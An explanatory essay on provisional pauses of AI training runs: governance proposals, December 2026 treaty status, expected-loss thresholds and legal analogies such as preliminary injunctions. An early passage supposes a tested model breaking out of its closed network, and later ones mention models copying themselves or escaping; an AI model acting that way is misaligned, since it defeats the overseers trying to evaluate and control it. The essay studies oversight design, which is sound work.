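# Do short provisional pauses justify acting on weaker evidence of AI danger?

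## What a provisional pause is and what is claimed for it

A provisional pause is a short stop to the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. An oversight body imposes it when early signs of danger appear, then confirms or lifts it after a review. Stopping a harmless project indefinitely does a lot of damage, so most people would want strong evidence before an indefinite stop. A stop of a few weeks should do much less damage, and supporters infer that weaker evidence is enough to justify it. This inference rests on claims about how much damage pauses do and how reviewers behave, and those claims may turn out to be false.

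### Training runs, triggers and early evidence

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computational process that optimises these numbers, including both the long first stage on general data and later rounds of adjustment. The paper contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone. A frontier run aims to produce a model roughly as capable as the best in existence, or more so. Its size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that the chips perform. DeepSeek-V3,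 a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Runs on this scale last weeks or months. Developers save copies of the model during training, so testers can examine it early and a stopped run can restart from the last copy.

A trigger is an event that, under some rule, obliges or entitles someone to stop a training run. The simplest trigger is the run's size, measured in computation. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any run above a critical amount of computation. Size is easy to define and leaves little to dispute afterwards, but it is only a rough guide to what a particular model can do. Scher and colleagues also rely on size. They would prefer to set limits by capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before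 training it.

For a trigger tied to test results, evaluators give the model tasks at which success would be alarming, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design a biological weapon, and the model fails if it scores above an agreed threshold. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) assess how ready the tools needed for a halt are. They see no technological hurdle to defining a limit on computation, but they judge that defining measurable capability levels would still take significant effort.

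Results of this kind rarely settle the matter on the day they come in. Suppose an outside tester examines a saved copy of a model halfway through a training run and finds that it breaks out of its closed network in a few of several dozen attempts. The tester may have left a gap in the network's security by mistake or scored some doubtful attempts generously, but a better-prepared tester might also have seen the model escape every time. So a second team has to repeat the test, and somebody has to read the records to find out how the model escaped. Then the developer, who knows the training data and set-up better than any outsider, gets to respond, and may show that the test was faulty or that the behaviour is real but can be fixed. All this takes time, and training continues meanwhile unless someone stops it.

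A provisional pause is a short stop of fixed length that a body imposes on the basis of preliminary evidence and must confirm or lift after a review. Preliminary evidence means signs of danger that nobody has yet replicated or fully analysed and that the developer has not yet responded to. A definitive halt has no set end, and the body may order one only once the evidence meets the full standard.

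The body can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, where it stops a harmless run, and a miss, where it lets a dangerous one continue. A pause on a harmless run is a false alarm even if the body lifts it three weeks later, but supporters claim that a false alarm this short does little harm. A body that waits for full evidence can still err, because if the run is dangerous, the miss is under way while it waits.

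### Moratoria and voluntary delays

A general moratorium, such as the one the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked for, does not require anyone to find fault with a particular model. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) instead proposes that developers stop only after a model fails a test, and names this trigger as one of the main differences between its scheme and a general moratorium. Barnett and Scher go further than the open letter in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), arguing for a global halt on frontier development, potentially lasting decades, until there are robust technical solutions to the dangers they foresee. The evidence for such a halt concerns the whole field, and a review of a few weeks could not settle whether the halt is justified.

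A provisional pause differs from a voluntary delay in who decides. A company can hold back its own model on a hunch, for as long as it likes, and needs nobody's permission to start again. The halts that AI companies imposed on their own work in the summer of 2026 were voluntary delays. An outside body that imposes a pause overrides the company's decision, so it owes a justification that a company delaying its own work does not. This is why the standard of evidence matters much more for an imposed pause.

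### Proposals for stops tied to test results

Alaga and Schuett, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out an early and detailed scheme for pausing. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it, doesn't release it or similar models, and doesn't publish related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. During the pause, the developer contains the model and analyses why it failed, possibly with extra auditors who repeat the tests. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

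The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power. Developers might act voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, all submit to one auditor, or answer to a regulator under a law. Alaga and Schuett thought the single-auditor version was close to the best mix of usefulness and feasibility, and wanted legal requirements eventually.

Alaga and Schuett call pausing a very intrusive measure and say that the danger threshold should be very high, so they should not be read as arguing for action on weak evidence. They also warn that a scheme that overlooks dangerous models defeats its purpose, and they leave open how to balance the two concerns. They cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that AI laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts were agreeing about detected danger, so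 the result gives little indication of what they would want if danger were only suspected.

The MIRI draft treaty comes closer in some respects. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition with a technical body to run it. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need prior approval, and the technical body could monitor the run and ask for copies of the model. If the monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body could order a pause of that run or of a whole class of runs.

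"Worrisome" looks like a low bar, and the clause does not require the body to wait for a replication or for the developer's answer. But the pause would last until the body deems it safe to proceed. The argument for provisional pauses does not support an open-ended pause on weak evidence, because it depends on the pause being short.

The draft does set a time limit elsewhere. The head of the technical body may change the FLOP thresholds at once if inaction poses a security risk, but after thirty days the change needs the approval of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Adding the same limit to the pause order would create something much like a provisional pause. Two features would still limit its use. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so presumably either government could undo a pause as soon as the body ordered it. The monitored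 band also lies below the frontier. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, while runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's would be illegal from the start unless the body granted an exception.

Barnett and colleagues describe a related mechanism in their paper on halting. Governments would define capability levels, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help, and attach a required response to each, possibly a halt. They want any halt to be reversible "once safety is assured". The paper is a sketch, and MIRI describes the ideas as preliminary in its own notice of it.

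In this plan, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme and the draft treaty's pause clause, the pause ends when somebody is satisfied that continuing is safe. With a fixed-length pause, by contrast, the run resumes unless the review confirms the danger. Because it is hard to show that a model is safe, the choice between these defaults could easily decide how long a pause lasts.

AI companies have their own versions. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and respond to dangerous capabilities. A well-built framework specifies the level of protection each test result requires and commits the company to pausing if it cannot provide that protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation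 and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" when describing pauses, and it was unclear who had the final decision.

These scores measure what the companies had written down, which may differ from what they would do. Still, a promise to consider pausing gives outsiders very little to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

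None of these proposals has all the parts of a provisional pause. Test-based triggers are common, and the draft treaty gives an outside body the power to stop a run and, in a separate clause, sets a thirty-day limit. But no proposal includes a stop that begins on preliminary evidence and expires by a fixed date.

### International rules as of December 2026

No international agreement now in force appears to let any body stop a training run, on test results or any other grounds. The most developed candidate for a binding treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It had 21 signatories by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's notice of Albania's signature (2026). To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*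 (Portfolio.hu, 2026), a Hungarian report of 25 September, found only one ratification, from the European Union.

The encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the convention also has a three-month waiting period after the fifth ratification and takes effect on the first of the following month. Even if four more parties had ratified it by the end of September, it could not have taken effect before 1 January 2027. It would not help much here even if it were in effect, because its purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the conference of its parties would not be a court or a sanctioning authority.

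In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Either side might use the channel to warn about a training run, but a warning would not give the other side any authority to act. In November the two presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. President Trump has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

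The United Nations has had a scientific panel and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance since August 2025. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement between countries. Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The European Union's AI Act does set binding rules for powerful models, but they apply only to developers who want to operate in the EU market. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* describes duties to document models and fines for developers who fail to comply.

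An international power to pause would therefore have to be built from nothing, and its design affects who gets to judge the evidence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds two models of enforcement in the literature. In one, a violation leads to sanctions or goes to the UN Security Council, as with other treaties. In the other, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any one can halt development by withholding its key. The keys would make a pause quick but would also let a single government act on whatever evidence it found convincing. Neither arrangement looks close to being adopted. Scher and colleagues say in the 2026 conference version of their paper that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

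### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for acting on weaker evidence does not depend on which body holds the power. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The evidence needed for a stop depends on the cost of being wrong, and a simple formula turns the costs of a false alarm and a miss into the probability of danger above which stopping is the better choice. Few people dispute this as a general rule, though some doubt that it can be trusted when the feared loss is enormous.

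2. A short pause is cheap when it is wrong. This is disputed: Alaga and Schuett accept that pausing might cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, although their pause also covers the release of models and has no time limit.

3. A review during the pause will tell danger from false alarm. This is disputed, since a few weeks may be too short for the slower methods of examining a model, and some reviews may not need a pause at all.

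4. The body will lift the pause if the alarm fails. This is disputed because reviewers may hesitate to release a run that they themselves flagged, in which case the provisional pause becomes a definitive halt obtained on weak evidence.

5. So weaker evidence suffices for a provisional pause than for a definitive halt. This follows only as far as the premises hold, and even people who grant all four can disagree about how much weaker the evidence may be.

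## How unequal error costs lower the evidence needed

The argument's first premise is that the evidence needed for a stop depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If the body can only let a training run continue or impose a definitive halt, this premise can be made exact with a few lines of algebra.

### The threshold for a definitive halt

Suppose an oversight body has received a worrying test result about one training run. Let p be the probability that the run is dangerous, given all the evidence so far. Letting a dangerous run continue (a miss) causes a loss L, and halting a harmless run (a false alarm) causes a loss C. Suppose L is 1,000 units and C is 100, so a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the losses.

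An option's expected loss is the size of the loss it might cause, multiplied by the probability of that loss. Going on has an expected loss of pL, because it does harm only if the run is dangerous. Halting has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, because it does harm only if the run is harmless. So halting is the better choice when

pL > (1 − p)C.

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives p(L + C) > C, and therefore

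p > C/(C + L).

With the figures above, the action threshold for a definitive halt is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. At p = 5%, continuing the run has an expected loss of 50 units and halting it has an expected loss of 95, so the body should let it continue. At p = 20%, the expected losses are 200 and 80, so the body should halt the run.

The formula leaves out what a developer loses when the body halts a run that really is dangerous, because that run would have to stop anyway and the loss does not come from a mistake. The formula also assumes that a halt averts all of L, which may overstate the benefit. If another developer would soon train a similar model, a halt might avert only half the loss. The body should then use 500 instead of 1,000, which raises the threshold to 16.7%.

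The threshold falls as false alarms get cheaper:

| Cost of a false alarm (C) | Action threshold when L = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. When C is much smaller than L, the threshold is roughly C/L, so halving the loss from a false alarm roughly halves the threshold. A provisional pause is a third option that needs its own calculation, because it prevents the loss L only if the review then catches the danger. Putting the loss from a pause, say 5 units, straight into the formula would give a threshold of 0.5%, but this ignores the chance that the review misses the danger.

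The body needs enough evidence to raise p to the threshold, so a lower threshold requires less evidence. How far a test result raises p depends on how likely danger seemed before the test and how much more often dangerous runs produce such a result than harmless ones do. Suppose the body thought beforehand that 1% of runs like this one were dangerous, and that dangerous runs produce the result five times as often as harmless ones. The result then raises p to about 4.8%. That is well below the threshold when a false alarm costs 100 units, but just enough to meet it when a false alarm costs 50. The same evidence can therefore justify a stop when a false alarm would do little harm, but not when it would do more.

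A body that halts a run at p = 10% still thinks the run is probably harmless. If it halted a hundred such runs, about ninety of the halts would be false alarms, for a total loss of 9,000 units. If it let all hundred continue, there would be about ten misses, for a total loss of 10,000. Halting is slightly better even though most of the halts would be mistakes. Making false alarms less harmful would strengthen the case for halting, but it would not make any of the runs more likely to be dangerous. So the body should not announce that a run is dangerous just because p has crossed the threshold, and any later review should start from 10% rather than presume that the run is dangerous.

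### Preliminary injunctions in American courts

Judges have faced this problem for a long time. In the United States a plaintiff can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the defendant until the court has decided who is right. The judge has to rule quickly and on an incomplete record. The law professor John Leubsdorf proposed in 1978 that the judge should compare the losses each side can expect from a mistaken ruling. Richard Posner, an appeals judge known for applying economics to law, later turned the proposal into algebra. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that a judge should grant the injunction only if

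P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

In Posner's formula, P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses an injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants one. Replacing P with p, Hp with L and Hd with C gives the rule for halting a training run. Posner adds harms to third parties to whichever side they fall on. This matters a good deal for AI, because most of the loss from a dangerous model would fall on people who had no part in the dispute.

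Only irreparable harm counts, meaning harm that a judgment after the trial could not make good. In the case, a small, insolvent maker of surgical staplers had tried to drop its distributor, which was holding unsold stock worth between $10 million and almost $30 million. Nobody had calculated what the distributor stood to lose. Posner judged that the loss was probably substantial, and irreparable because the manufacturer could not pay damages. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover any harm to the manufacturer from a mistaken injunction. Posner upheld the injunction without putting a number on any of the terms in his formula.

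A bond of this kind reduces the irreparable harm that a false alarm does to the defendant. An oversight body could likewise promise to compensate developers whose runs turn out to be harmless, although this would shift much of the loss to taxpayers rather than remove it. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) also describes the reverse arrangement, in which the defendant avoids the injunction by posting a bond to cover the plaintiff's harm. A developer could not credibly offer this against a catastrophe, because no company could post a large enough bond and some of the victims might not survive to be compensated.

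### How far the scale may slide

Courts had used a rougher version of the same idea for decades. In *Hamilton Watch Co. v. Benrus Watch Co.* (1953), Benrus had bought a large block of shares in Hamilton, a competitor, and the trial judge had barred it from voting them until the trial. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order. Hamilton did not have to be certain of winning. If the balance of hardships tipped "decidedly" in the plaintiff's favour, it was ordinarily enough to raise questions "so serious, substantial, difficult and doubtful" that they deserved fuller investigation. The judges saw no substantial harm to Benrus from temporarily losing its votes, but thought Hamilton would have suffered considerably without the order.

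Lawyers call this a sliding scale because a stronger showing of hardship makes up for a weaker one on the merits (who is legally in the right). It works like C/(C + L), except that the plaintiff must still raise a serious question, however lopsided the hardships are.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) put the sliding scale in doubt. Environmental groups had sued the US Navy over sonar training off southern California, which they believed was injuring whales and dolphins. A trial judge ordered the Navy to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The lower courts held that plaintiffs with a strong case on the merits needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely. It also restated the whole test, under which plaintiffs must show that they are likely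 to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of equities tips in their favour and that an injunction is in the public interest.

On a strict reading, each of these is a separate requirement. If "likely" means more likely than not, the threshold on the merits cannot fall below 50%, however unequal the costs. Lynch (2023), in *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law*, found that federal appeals courts disagreed over this. The Fourth and Tenth Circuits had dropped the sliding scale while the Second and Ninth had kept it, so a national forest in Utah had less protection than one in Arizona. Lynch considers the strict reading a mistake, partly because the justices could have decided the case on the balance of harms alone.

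Weaker evidence can justify a halt when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If the probability of danger is 40%, a body that acts only above 50% would have to let the run continue, at an expected loss of 400 units, compared with 60 for a halt. A 50% threshold makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad.

The result in the Navy's case is fairly consistent with weighing the harms on each side. The Navy said that it had used this sonar in those waters for forty years without one documented injury to a marine mammal, and each extra shutdown could take away several days of training. Another part of the ruling is more of a problem for supporters of provisional pauses. The appeals court had noted that the Navy could return to ask for a change if the order really prevented it from training. The Supreme Court answered that by then it might be too late. A developer in a close race could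 say the same about a pause. Even if the body can lift an order later, some of the damage may happen while the order is in force.

### Provisional measures in international law

An international body with the power to pause training might borrow its standard from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which can order provisional measures while a dispute between states is pending. Since a 2009 order in a case between Belgium and Senegal, the court has required that the rights a state claims be at least plausible. The state must also show that those rights face an urgent risk of irreparable harm and that the measures would protect them. The court must have at least a provisional basis for jurisdiction.

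Showing that a claim is plausible takes much less evidence than showing that it is likely, but some claims still fail the test. In 2017 the International Court of Justice refused Ukraine provisional measures on its claim that Russia was breaching a treaty against the financing of terrorism, because Ukraine had not offered enough evidence of the intention, knowledge and purpose that the treaty requires. The court did grant measures on Ukraine's separate claim of racial discrimination.

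The ICJ's low bar is reasonable partly because many of its orders require very little of an innocent state. In January 2020 it ordered Myanmar to prevent acts of genocide against the Rohingya and to preserve evidence. The Genocide Convention already bound Myanmar to prevent genocide, so most of the order added no new duties for a state that was obeying the law. Other orders demand much more. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. An order to stop training an AI model is also demanding, because a developer whose training run is harmless has to stop something it was entitled to do. The ICJ's practice is therefore weaker support for a low bar for such orders than it first appears.

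ICJ provisional measures can also last a long time, because they are provisional only in the sense that they end when the case does. In October 2008 the court ordered Georgia and Russia to refrain from racial discrimination in the territories they had just fought over. The order lapsed two and a half years later, in April 2011, when the court found that it had no jurisdiction over the case.

Trade law has a closer model. The World Trade Organization's Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement covers national rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. Member states must normally base these rules on a scientific risk assessment. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a state to adopt a provisional measure based on "available pertinent information". The state must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment, and must review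 the measure within a reasonable time.

The WTO's Appellate Body has enforced these duties. In 1999 it ruled against Japan, which had made exporters prove that their pest treatment worked on each variety of a fruit. Japan could not rely on Article 5.7 because it had neither sought the missing information nor reviewed the measure in time. In a 2003 case about Japanese restrictions on apples, the Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient only when it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk. A state cannot invoke Article 5.7 merely because some doubt remains after extensive research.

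Under a rule like this, an oversight body could pause a run on a first alarming result, but it would have to end the pause if it failed to commission a second test. This is sensible, since the duty to investigate prevents weak evidence from justifying a pause indefinitely. However, Article 5.7 sets no fixed deadline, and what counts as a reasonable period depends on the case. In practice, a measure can last until the state withdraws it or another state wins a dispute against it, which may take years. If a pause expires on a set date, the body has to produce the evidence by then to extend it, so the developer does not have to sue to end it.

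### Doubts about the inputs

All these rules depend on someone's estimate of how likely and how bad the harm would be. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, attacked Posner's formula soon after it appeared, arguing that it makes guesses look precise. Much of her criticism concerns Leubsdorf's example of a poor man who claims an extra $20 a month in welfare payments. The money is worth $32 a month to him because it would let him buy food in bulk. Over the five months before judgment, he has $160 at stake and the welfare agency has $100. If his chance of winning is 40%, refusing the injunction costs him an expected $64 and granting it costs the agency an expected $60, so the judge should grant it. Mullenix points out that at 38% the judge should refuse it, because his expected loss falls to $60.80 and the agency's rises to $62. She doubts that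 any such percentage is more than the judge's intuition.

The flip does little damage because both choices have almost the same expected loss near the threshold, so picking the wrong one costs only $1.20 in this case. In the training run example, when the body chooses wrongly, each percentage point between the true risk and the threshold adds 11 units of expected loss, about an eighth of either option's expected loss at the threshold. Large errors do much more damage. If the body mistakes a 30% risk for a 3% one, it will let the run continue at an expected loss of 300 units, compared with 70 for a halt. The body can therefore manage without precise figures, but it does need to get the rough size of the risk right.

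Mullenix's complaint about manipulation is harder to answer. The $32 is the plaintiff's own valuation, and if he had said $35 he would have been due the injunction even at 38%. She warns that under such a rule the highest bidder can buy an injunction. Anyone who wants a training run halted can likewise raise the estimate of L by describing a worse disaster. She also quotes the law professor Laurence Tribe's warning that easily measured quantities tend to dwarf the rest. That would favour the developer, who can produce invoices for idle chips, while the harm from a dangerous model can only be guessed at. There is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out.

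Posner said in his ruling that he did not want to force judges into a "quantitative straitjacket", and that the formula only showed how the usual factors relate to one another. The remedies scholar Douglas Laycock, whom Bray quotes, broadly accepts the formula on those terms. He thinks each variable stands for a range of possible developments, so judges should think in terms such as a strong or weak case, and severe harm or none.

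One of the cases that Mullenix criticises suggests that a judge can apply such a threshold without calculating anything. A federal judge in Wisconsin found that the harms to the two sides roughly balanced and that the plaintiffs' chances were "rather low", and refused the injunction. Mullenix concludes that the formula added only an appearance of science. But equal harms put the threshold at 50%, and a judge can see that a low probability falls short of that.

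A body that refuses to write down numbers still has to judge how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If it lets a run continue when it believes the chance of danger is one in five, it is treating a false alarm as at least a quarter as bad as a miss. It could make manipulation harder by publishing rough values for L and C before anyone knows which run the tests will flag.

Lichtman (2002), in *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief*, argues that courts are usually as uncertain about the harms as about the merits, so they cannot make up for a shaky estimate of p by using equally shaky estimates of L and C. This is right, although uncertainty about the harms does not by itself change the threshold. If L is equally likely to be 100 or 1,900, its average is still 1,000, and a body that wants the lowest expected loss can use that average. But the average may itself be wrong.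 If L is really half of what the body thinks and C is double, the correct threshold is 28.6%. If L is double and C is half, it is 2.4%.

The decision is more complicated when the evidence bears on both the chance of danger and its size. Suppose p is 10%, but the test result points mostly to mild kinds of danger. If the run is dangerous, the loss has a 90% chance of being 100 units and a 10% chance of being 1,900, so the average loss from a miss is 280 units. Continuing the run then has an expected loss of 28 units and halting it 90, so the body should let it continue even though p is above 9.1%. Combining the probability of any danger at all with the loss from the worst kind would be a mistake, and probably an easy one to make when a test result is both alarming and vague.

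Lichtman's later article, *Irreparable Benefits* (2007), argues that a mistaken order harms one party and also gives the other an irreversible gain, which courts usually ignore. He counts these gains as errors, partly because they encourage people to bring doubtful cases. If an oversight body accepted reports from a developer's competitors, they would have a similar reason to raise false alarms. Valuing that effect at 50 units would raise the threshold from 9.1% to 13%. That value may be too high, since a competitor's gain partly offsets the developer's loss for society as a whole.

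### What the order is for

The purpose of the order also affects how much an error in p matters. Bray finds three purposes in preliminary injunctions. They can preserve remedies that the court may want later, preview the final decision so that the parties settle, or bring that decision forward. A judge preserves options, for example, by forbidding the owner of a disputed house to demolish it before the trial. Previewing and accelerating are useful only if the judge can predict the outcome well. A wrong prediction matters much less when the purpose is to preserve options, because the judge mainly needs to know what would be lost by waiting and what burden the order would impose.

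The best argument for a provisional pause is that it preserves options. If the oversight body waits for full evidence and the model escapes in the meantime, a definitive halt comes too late. But investors and foreign governments would probably read the pause as a sign of the final decision, and a body that wanted a definitive halt but lacked the evidence for one might use a pause to get it early. Preliminary evidence is a poor basis for signalling a final decision or for imposing a definitive halt early. Bray doubts that courts can ever fully separate these purposes, since the parties will always look for signals in an order. He therefore wants judges who are preserving options to reveal no more of their view of the merits than necessary, and an oversight body could do the same.

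Part of his reasoning applies poorly to AI, though. He thinks judges should give the merits less weight because they can predict harm more reliably. In his example, a logging case, both sides agreed that more than 1,600 acres of forest would be cut without an injunction. With a flagged training run, the parties disagree about whether there would be any harm at all. Lichtman's 2007 article argues instead that courts should concentrate on the merits, which he thinks they are better at judging. His view may suit training runs better, because evaluators can at least repeat a test to improve their estimate of p, but nobody can run an experiment to measure L.

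American judges can issue a temporary restraining order on weaker evidence than a preliminary injunction needs, sometimes without hearing the other side. The order expires after at most fourteen days unless the court extends it. Bray sees nothing special about fourteen days, and thinks the evidence might support an order lasting one day, ten, or a hundred, depending on how weak it is. He wants courts to put expiry dates on more of their injunctions and to set milestones at which they would reconsider them.

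This is close to the argument for provisional pauses. A false alarm does more harm the longer the pause lasts, so extending a pause should require stronger evidence. A body that pauses a run for a week on one test result should need more than that to pause it for a month. Bray also warns that a judge who has announced an early view tends to stick to it. This bears on the argument's fourth premise, that the body will lift the pause if later evidence doesn't support the alarm.

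### When the feared loss is enormous

So far a miss has been only ten times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose instead that a dangerous run could kill everyone, and that the body therefore sets L at 100 million units, a million times C. The threshold falls to about one in a million. The body would then have to halt nearly every frontier run, even those that had passed all their tests, because no test available today could show that the risk is so small. The MIRI researchers' case for halting all frontier development is different because it rests on the claim that disaster is probable, not on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss.

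Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a dialogue that Nick Bostrom published in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until the expected gain is worth more than the wallet. Similarly, anyone who wants to stop a training run can describe a loss large enough to make the formula favour a halt.

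Courts prevent this by requiring a minimum standard of evidence. Lichtman holds that a plaintiff with a preposterous claim should get no injunction, whatever the irreparable consequences. Bray would refuse one to any plaintiff who cannot show a serious question on the merits, and the ICJ's plausibility test sets much the same requirement. Such a minimum can appear to increase expected loss greatly. If L is 100 million units, a 1% minimum would require the body to allow a run with a 0.9% chance of danger, accepting an expected loss of 900,000 units to avoid a loss of 100 units from a false alarm.

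The best defence of a floor is that very small probabilities of this kind are not really estimates. Nobody can tell a one-in-ten-thousand risk from a one-in-ten-million risk for a new sort of model, yet with these figures the body should halt the run at the first and let it continue at the second. The floor should probably not be a percentage, and the body could instead require specific evidence about the run, such as a failed test that another team can try to repeat. Others can then check whether that evidence is wrong, which they can't do with a general fear about AI.

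An older proposal, made by the French naturalist Buffon in 1777, is to treat any chance below one in ten thousand as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of fifty-six ignores a chance of about that size that he will die within the day. The cut-off is arbitrary, and small risks add up. If ten thousand runs each carried a nine in a hundred thousand risk of disaster, each risk would fall below the cut-off, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 59%.

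The body could also cap L. If no loss counted as more than 10,000 units, the threshold for a definitive halt could not fall below about 1%. This keeps the formula usable, but it treats all catastrophes above the cap as equally bad, which many people would find hard to accept when some would kill more people than others.

It may be better to look for large losses on both sides. Critics of precautionary rules, the law professor Cass Sunstein among them, have long argued that precautions create risks of their own. A halt might, for example, let a developer with poorer safeguards take the lead. Let q be the probability that halting a run leads to the same catastrophe by another route. Halting then has an expected loss of (1 − p)C + qL, and the threshold becomes

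p > (C + qL)/(C + L).

If q is one in a thousand, the threshold in the original example rises only from 9.1% to 9.2%. But as L grows, the threshold falls toward q and never below it, so even an unlimited loss cannot justify a halt unless p is above 0.1%. This approach uses only expected loss and needs no arbitrary cut-off, but q is at least as hard to estimate as p, and a developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

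For a body that has to decide within days, requiring specific, checkable evidence is probably the most practical of these limits. Supporters of provisional pauses also have a reason to avoid relying on enormous losses, because if L is a million times C, even a definitive halt needs almost no evidence and the shortness of the pause hardly matters.

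## What a review can reveal, and whether it needs a pause

An oversight body that can only halt a run or let it continue has to act on the evidence it already has. A provisional pause lets it look more closely before deciding. The value of this option depends on how well reviewers can tell dangerous runs from harmless ones, which is the argument's third premise. It also depends on whether the run has to stop during the review, which is often unnecessary.

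### Pause and review as a third option

The value of information is the benefit of finding something out before acting. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two ways of measuring it. In 1961, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer used the expected gain in utility from learning the answer before choosing. In 1967, Ronald Howard used the most a decision-maker should pay to learn it. The two measures can differ for someone who dislikes risk, but they agree for a body that only wants to minimize expected loss. For such a body, the value of information is how much its expected loss falls if it can decide after a test result instead of before.

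Suppose the review catches a share s of dangerous runs and wrongly keeps a share r of harmless runs stopped. In the base case s is 0.9 and r is 0.1, and the pause itself causes a loss c of 5 units. These figures are illustrative, like the 1,000 units for a miss (L) and the 100 for a definitive halt of a harmless run (C). The expected loss from pausing and reviewing is

c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)rC.

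The body loses c in every case. If the run is dangerous, the review misses the danger with probability 1 − s, in which case the run resumes and all of L follows. If the run is harmless, the review wrongly confirms the danger with probability r, in which case the pause becomes a definitive halt.

At p = 5%, the three terms are 5, 5 and 9.5, which add up to 19.5 units, compared with 50 for going on and 95 for a definitive halt. The ranking changes with the probability of danger:

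| Probability of danger (p) | Going on | Definitive halt | Pause and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 15.9 |
| 5% | 50 | 95 | 19.5 |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 33 |
| 60% | 600 | 40 | 69 |

Pausing is better than going on when c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)rC is less than pL. Collecting the terms in p gives

p > (c + rC)/(sL + rC),

which is 15/910, or 1.6%. Comparing the pause with a definitive halt in the same way gives

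p < ((1 − r)C − c)/((1 − s)L + (1 − r)C),

which is 85/190, or about 45%. Between 1.6% and 45%, the pause is the best of the three.

If the body can only halt a run or let it continue, it should halt the run when the probability of danger is above 9.1%. Adding a provisional pause lowers the probability at which the body should first step in, as its supporters claim, but it also raises the threshold for an immediate definitive halt from 9.1% to 45%. A run with a 20% chance of being dangerous would be halted under the first rule but reviewed first under the second. Developers therefore also benefit from the pause, at least in theory.

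If the body pauses a thousand runs that each have a 5% chance of being dangerous, and its reviews are right nine times out of ten, they catch 45 of the 50 dangerous runs and miss five. They release 855 of the 950 harmless runs and wrongly keep 95 stopped. About two-thirds of the 140 runs that stay stopped are therefore harmless. A review that finds danger raises its probability only from 5% to 32%, because harmless runs are so much more common. That is enough to justify a definitive halt if no further evidence is available. If a second team could carry out an equally good, independent review, another pause would be better, with an expected loss of 44 units compared with 68 for a halt. A second review that relied on the same tests would add less, because it would share many of the first one's mistakes.

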